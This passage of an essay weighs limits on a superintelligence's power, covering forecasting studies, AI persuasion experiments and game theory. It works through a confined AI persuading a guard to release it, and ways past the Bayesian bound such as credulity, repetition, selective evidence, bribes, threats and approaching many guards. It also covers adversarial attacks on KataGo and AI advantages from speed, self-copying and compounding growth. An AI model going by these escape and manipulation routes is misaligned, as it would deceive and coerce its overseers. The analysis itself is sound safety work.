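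Chaos may make people hard to predict without preventing others from controlling them. If atomic noise averages out somewhere in the brain, the uncertainty that matters for predicting a person comes from their surroundings, and whoever controls those surroundings could influence it.

### One data set and 160 teams

The Fragile Families Challenge measured how well people can predict individual lives. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents around 2000. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave research teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

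The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model)/(squared error of always guessing the average),

so 0 means that the model is no better than guessing the average and 1 means that it is always right. In 2020 the organizers reported the results of 160 teams. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11% smaller than guessing the average does. The most complex models were barely better than a simple formula with four variables.

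The teams used many different methods, so it is unlikely that they all missed the same large pattern. But their results measure how well outcomes can be predicted from one data set, not how well every possible observer could predict them. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. Their 2024 paper distinguishes between error that no method could remove with the given data and error caused by learning from too few examples. Some causes of error, such as a death in the family, hadn't happened yet when the children were nine, while others had happened but weren't covered by the survey.

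A superintelligence could reduce some of this error by collecting more data. Messages, medical records and bank accounts contain much that a survey misses, though they wouldn't allow it to predict a car accident four years away.

### Bots against superforecasters

Geopolitical forecasts are easier to compare, because everyone can answer the same questions. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average of

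(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

In late 2025, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its benchmark, ForecastBench, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

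That comparison has several weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are about weather, sports and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. Even some questions from forecasting platforms are like this, such as one cited in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these objections are reasonable.

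The benchmark also shows AI systems the current market price for questions from prediction markets, which they can simply repeat. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably did better.

Live tournaments give better evidence because people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these average scores per question, where a negative number means that the professionals won:

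| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as last summer's more than 90% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

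In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, people took the first two places in spring and an AI came third. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with one of the AI forecasting companies and attributes much of its system's strength to diligence. The system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one question it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

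AI has caught up with top forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but we would also see it if AI were on its way past human level. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats their prediction as a good test and expects a decisive answer within about two years.

### How much uncertainty is left

AI forecasting can't keep improving at the same rate for long. A drop of 0.016 a year from 0.081 would bring the Brier score to zero in about five years, which is impossible while anything about the future is uncertain. If the best available information gives an event a probability of p, even an ideal forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p). An ideal forecaster would score about 0.081 on events that are all about 91% or 9% likely, but a mediocre forecaster could get the same score on events that a better one would find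 almost certain, so we can't distinguish these cases by the score alone.

Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI forecasting to level off near the best humans. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for football games and 6% for movie revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games close, for example with salary caps. Markets beat a guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points on the sports questions, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, which mostly has geopolitical questions.

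The essay then estimates the ceiling from three comparisons. An ideal AI might improve on top forecasters as much as markets improved on simple statistics, as much as the best forecasting team improved on ordinary professionals, or as much as chess programs have improved on grandmasters. On these assumptions, if a market gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, the ideal AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. The author calls some of the arithmetic "napkin math", and forecasting may not resemble any of the three. Still, the estimates show how AI could far outperform people by tournament standards and remain uncertain about most wars and elections.

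An AI that makes plans needs a different kind of forecast, about what will happen if it does one thing instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail the best people. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI systems on the strategy game Freeciv. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real country.

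### Forecasts that people can defy

A person who hears a prediction about their own choice can make it wrong by choosing differently. Suppose a forecaster has to tell Anna whether she will order tea or coffee, and she has decided to order whichever drink the forecaster doesn't name. The forecaster will be wrong, even if it has a perfect scan of her brain and chaos plays no part. The argument works like Turing's proof about the halting problem, in which a program does the opposite of what another program predicts for it.

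Anna is still predictable, though, because anyone who overhears the forecast knows what she will order. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret until she has chosen. The limit therefore applies to advisers who have to tell people what they will do, but not to a manipulator who has no reason to tell them.

Even a public forecast can be right if people react to it gradually. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for economic forecasts in the same year. For example, suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters switch to the underdog. If a forecast of f percent leads to a result of

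55 − 0.3 × (f − 50),

then publishing 55 produces a result of 53.5, and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 53.85 produces 53.85. The method fails for Anna because her reaction jumps from one drink to the other, with no forecast in between that makes itself true.

Policymakers can also make a good forecast look inaccurate by acting on it. If diplomats read that a war is likely and prevent it, the forecaster's score falls even though the forecast was useful.

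### The judge and the prosecutor

Persuasion has a theorem of its own. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) asks how far someone can influence a listener who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The main constraint is that the listener's beliefs after each possible message, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each message is, must average to the original belief:

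Σ P(message) × P(guilty | message) = P(guilty).

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

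Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if there is a perfect one. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% probability of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent.

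No investigation can raise the number of convictions above 60, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 are. In general, the probability of bringing a listener from an initial belief p to a belief of at least t is at most p/t. A superintelligence can't exceed this bound, however many messages it sends.

The bound is strict when the listener starts out very doubtful. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that a confined AI is safe and would release it only if that estimate rose to 90%. By the guard's reckoning, the chance that the AI secures its release is at most 1/90, or about 1.1%. If the AI is in fact dangerous, the chance is at most about 0.1%, because evidence strong enough to convince the guard rarely turns up when the conclusion is false.

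### Ways past the bound

People aren't ideal Bayesian reasoners, and a persuader can exploit each way in which they fall short. The same judge shows how much difference this makes:

- If the judge is credulous and takes every incriminating report as proof, the prosecutor can incriminate all 100 defendants and convict them all.
- Lies work only on a listener who gives them more weight than they deserve. A judge who knows how often the prosecutor lies will discount the reports, and the limit of 60 still holds.
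- Repeated contact helps if the listener counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the judge hears each report twice and treats the repetition as new evidence. A weaker investigation is then enough to convince the judge, and the prosecutor can convict about 76 defendants. With ten repetitions, it is 94.
- Control of what the listener sees can have a similar effect. Suppose a test always incriminates the guilty and incriminates an innocent person 10% of the time. A prosecutor who runs it 20 times on each defendant, and shows the judge only one incriminating result, can convict about 91. This works only if the judge thinks there was a single test.

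A persuader can also change the stakes without changing beliefs. A bribe or a threat may get the guard to open the door at 1%. The theorem also assumes that the listener has already thought through everything they know, but real people can be persuaded by an argument that contains no new facts.

The bound also applies to only one listener at a time. If an AI needs just one of a thousand guards to give in, and their decisions are independent, a 1.1% chance with each guard makes success almost certain.

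### Experiments on changing minds

Since the theorem's assumptions don't describe real people, only experiments can show how persuasive AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement.

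The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points relative to a control group. Talking with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in real elections to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in the two previous elections. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by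 about 10 points. The smaller American effects suggest that people are harder to persuade when they already know a lot about the candidates, though the countries differ in other ways.

These results also show that people don't behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. On average, voters in the experiment moved toward whichever candidate the chatbot supported, which ideal Bayesian voters wouldn't have done if they knew that researchers had picked the chatbot's side at random. The real voters may not have known how the side was picked, or may not have allowed enough for how one-sided the facts were.

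Neither experiment compared AI with skilled human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 bonus. After losing, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

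| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these groups was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the view being argued, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

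### Speed, facts and reading time

The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. With the same number of words, these models were no more persuasive than the best people, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines will do better where speed matters. But a persuader that can write quickly has no reason to slow down, so the result gives people little protection in practice.

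Larger models bring only modest gains. In the 2025 experiment, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Other changes mattered more:

- Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but had different further training, differed by 3.5 points.
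- For open models, choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies, according to a program trained to predict changes of opinion, added 2.3 points.
- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. That figure includes both true and false claims, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from false ones. Any persuasion that came from false claims would be an example of credulity, which is one of the ways to get past the theorem's bound.

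Reading speed may be the next obstacle. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which an average adult reads in about seven minutes. The conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, so the AI could at most roughly double its output before people ran out of time to read it. To do much better in one conversation, it would need more persuasive words. It could also talk to the same person every day for years, but no experiment has measured the effect of that.

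These plateaus come from studies of a few models, mostly in single conversations about politics with paid volunteers. No theorem sets a limit on persuasion near them. A more intelligent persuader might find arguments that neither debaters nor current models have thought of, or it might find that most people with settled opinions don't move much further.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest remains largely untested. People lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. In another of the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But people often give to charity voluntarily, an objection to such tests already raised in the essay. oliviahelens cites suicides that have been linked to chatbots. These are evidence that AI can contribute to terrible decisions, but not that it does so more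 effectively than a skilled human manipulator would. Researchers can't ethically run that comparison, but they could test smaller sacrifices, for example by measuring whether an AI can talk people into giving up part of their pay for something they had previously said they didn't want.

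## Contests with opponents

An AI that forecasts or persuades only slightly better than people could still beat them in most contests, because the result depends on the players' relative skill, not on how close either comes to perfect play. So a limit that binds every player may not protect the weaker one. A few theorems do protect weaker players, but only in contests with particular rules.

### Hard games and superhuman players

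Chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time. It is EXPTIME-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. In 1980 David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser showed that n × n Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The usual solution concept for contests is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has one, provided that players may choose at random. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proved that finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players. Solving a problem in PPAD is like following a corridor without junctions from a known entrance. The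 corridor must end somewhere, but walking to the end can take exponentially many steps, and nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

These results haven't kept programs from beating people. The developers of the chess program Stockfish describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the best hardware it examines over 500 million positions a second. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best chess programs' ratings above 3600, compared with Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

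A player wins by making better moves than the opponent, who faces the same enormous tree of possibilities. Even a strong player can be far from perfect. Researchers who had calculated perfect play for every position in the African board game awari used their results to check two leading programs that people had thought almost flawless. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

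### How small advantages add up

Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated D points higher than the opponent, the prediction is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The 476 points between Carlsen and the 2016 program Komodo give 0.94. *Complexity no Bar to AI* treats this as Komodo's chance of winning each game. If p is that chance, the chance of winning a best-of-five match is

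p³ × (1 + 3(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)²) = 0.998.

Carlsen would therefore win about one game in 17 but only one match in 500.

Much smaller advantages also add up. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins 59% of best-of-five matches, 84% of best-of-101 matches and over 99.9% of best-of-1,001 matches.

Draws change these figures, because different mixtures of results can produce the same average score. A player who wins 10% of games and draws the rest averages 0.55. In a five-game match, this player wins 41% of the time, ties 59% of the time, and never loses. The weaker player therefore has a good chance if a tie is enough, but no chance if only a win will do. Draws can also make a strong favorite safer. If Komodo's 0.94 came from 88% wins and 12% draws, it couldn't lose the match and would tie only about once in 40,000 matches.

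A match in July 2026 showed how small the advantage on each move can be. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played the program KataGo with a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

If two stones made the players roughly equal, KataGo gained about 17 points over nearly 150 moves of its own, or little more than a tenth of a point per move. Yet in the even games of 2016 and 2017, earlier programs beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0. Three games against Shin are weak evidence of KataGo's exact lead. The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns.

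Shin's tactics in the second game also suggest how a weaker player can limit compounding. He chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. A small advantage needs many rounds to become decisive, so the weaker side should prefer a short contest and protect any lead it starts with.

### A coin that nobody can outguess

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One wins a penny if the choices match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. If you flip a fair coin to make your choice, your opponent wins half the time whatever they do. A superintelligence that knew your whole life history would do no better than a child, because the coin flips have no pattern to find.

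John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If x and y are the players' randomized strategies and E(x, y) is the first player's average winnings, then

max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y).

This common figure is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy that wins at least this much on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that loses at most this much on average against any opponent.

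The value may still be bad for you. Suppose a guard has to protect two rooms, with a painting worth $3 million in one and a painting worth $1 million in the other. A thief enters one room and succeeds if the guard is in the other. A guard who always watches the expensive painting loses the cheap one every time. One who chooses the expensive room at random three quarters of the time limits the average loss to $750,000, since

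$3 million × 1/4 = $1 million × 3/4.

No thief can beat that average, but a museum might not survive it.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this idea in 2007 to randomize their checkpoints and dog patrols. Inspectors and auditors can use the same method. It works as long as the defender knows every possible move and the opponent can't see the choice in advance. Randomly choosing which of two doors to guard doesn't stop a thief who digs a tunnel. A superintelligence may be especially good at finding moves that nobody listed. People also need a real source of randomness. In the 1950s, machines built by Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger beat many people at matching pennies by finding patterns in choices that the players thought were unpredictable.

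Computers can calculate safe strategies for some much larger games. In poker, a program can play against itself and track how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives with the highest totals more often, and its average strategy gradually approaches an equilibrium. In 2015 researchers used a version of this method on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. If the players take turns dealing, even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the larger opening bet per hand, on average, against the resulting strategy. A person who followed it from a computer screen could therefore keep a superintelligence's average winnings close to zero. In 2017 a program called Libratus used related methods to beat four professionals at the harder version without fixed bet sizes.

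This protection largely disappears when there are more than two players or when their interests only partly conflict, as in most business rivalries and wars. You can play your part of a Nash equilibrium in a three-player game and still lose heavily if the other two cooperate against you.

### Games that end in a draw

Anyone who learns a few rules can draw every game of tic-tac-toe without relying on randomness, however skilled the opponent. Ernst Zermelo's work of 1913 led to the general result that in any finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

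The result doesn't establish how hard the drawing moves are to find. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, after a computation that took 18 years on and off. On a 9 × 9 Go board, KataGo's opening book rates many lines as draws. Most of these ratings stayed the same in the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), but they are the program's estimates, not proofs. Experts generally expect chess to be a draw too, but a person playing Stockfish unaided can lose by making a single mistake.

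It does help a person who has a similar program. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw. The human player adds little and can avoid losing by relying on the program.

Some real conflicts offer something like a draw. An investor who buys a share of the whole stock market earns roughly the market's return, minus fees, however clever the other traders are. A person can refuse to negotiate with a talented salesman. Someone with an unbreakable cipher can keep a message secret without outthinking the eavesdropper, though the eavesdropper may find a way to get the message without breaking the cipher. In each case, the weaker side can accept the existing situation, and the stronger side cannot force a change.

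In other conflicts, such as a race to develop technology, standing still is not a safe option. A company that leaves its product alone loses customers when a rival improves, and an army that stays in its trenches can lose to a new weapon. The more a contest rewards inventing new moves, the less these theorems protect the weaker side.

### Weak players who beat strong ones

Strength against most opponents doesn't guarantee strength against all. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each attacking program played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. While planning, the attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but couldn't see the numbers inside the network.

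The best program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games. Human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer.

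The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. In minimax terms, KataGo is highly exploitable, meaning that the best possible opponent would do much better against it than the value of the game. Wang and colleagues note that an idealized form of self-play training leads to an unexploitable strategy, but real training evidently stopped well short of that.

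Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each one. "Positions searched" is how much KataGo, or a similar program, looked ahead before each move:

| Defense | Positions searched | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
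| A different type of neural network, the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. When the program trained over nine rounds searched 4,096 positions, the attacker in the table won only 4% of games. But another attacker still won 42% when the program searched 65,536 positions. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring trick, which beginners can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues found that a program can easily learn to resist any one attack, but often remains vulnerable to a slightly different version.

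These tests used networks from 2024 or earlier. By September 2026, the volunteers who train KataGo had switched to new transformer models. The earlier tests included a transformer that still had the weakness, but it played much worse than KataGo's best network, so the new models need to be tested separately.

This offers modest encouragement to people facing a superintelligence. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can check its play in all of them, and even a very strong program may have serious weaknesses. But nothing guarantees that a weaker player can find them. The attackers had unlimited practice against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A superintelligence might not allow such practice, and it could search for weaknesses in human institutions and software in the same way.

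### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect people aided by narrow AI to remain competitive. They think people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals could beat people assisted by AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification.

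They doubt this would happen, because the real world is too unpredictable for "three-dimensional chess". Extra intelligence therefore helps an engineer, who can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, more than a strategist, who must wait ten years to see whether a plan works.

Long-range strategy may also be harder to learn. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, it learns little from attempts that reach a dead end. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. A company or a government also can't return to an earlier position and try something else, as a chess program can.

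One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs only a single long-range plan that works, so showing that most elaborate plans fail isn't enough. Another objection is that chaos affects some things more than others. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries, though nobody could have forecast the events along the way, and an AI could plan to accumulate both. The usual answer is that simple rules already capture these long trends, so a more complicated plan adds little.

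That answer may be right about planning, but an AI might not need a long-range plan to win eventually. Suppose one company's better engineering lets it grow by 7% a year while its rival grows by 5%. If they start at the same size, the first will be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years, even if neither ever looked more than a year ahead. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore holds only if people's own AIs give them the same short-term advantages. That depends largely on whether those AIs are about as capable as the opponent and do what people ask, and a theorem about chaos doesn't establish either.

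### Speed, resources and copies

The safe strategies in simple games depend on rules that a superintelligence might not have to follow. Tic-tac-toe is a draw only if the players take turns. A player who takes the center and then, after the opponent's reply, makes two moves in a row can always complete a line. An AI that thinks and acts much faster than people could make many moves for each of theirs. Speed can also defeat the strategy of flipping a coin in matching pennies, since an opponent who sees how the coin landed before choosing will win every round.

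Even when the coin stays secret, the richer player has an advantage. Suppose you have 10 pennies, your opponent has 990, and you play until one of you has nothing. Your chance of losing everything is

990/(10 + 990) = 99%.

The game is still fair on average, because you have a 1% chance of winning 990 pennies. Minimax protects only your average winnings, so you can still be ruined. Your best protection against ruin is to stop playing, if your opponent lets you.

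Numbers can matter more than individual skill. In a model of battle that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. Doubling the number therefore strengthens a force as much as making each fighter four times as effective. Real battles fit this model only loosely. Still, an AI that can copy itself could increase its numbers far faster than any army can recruit, although distant copies would have to wait for one another's messages.

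People start with some of these advantages. They own nearly all the world's factories, power stations and money, which work like handicap stones in Go. Two stones were enough for Shin, but nobody knows how large a head start people would need against a superintelligence.
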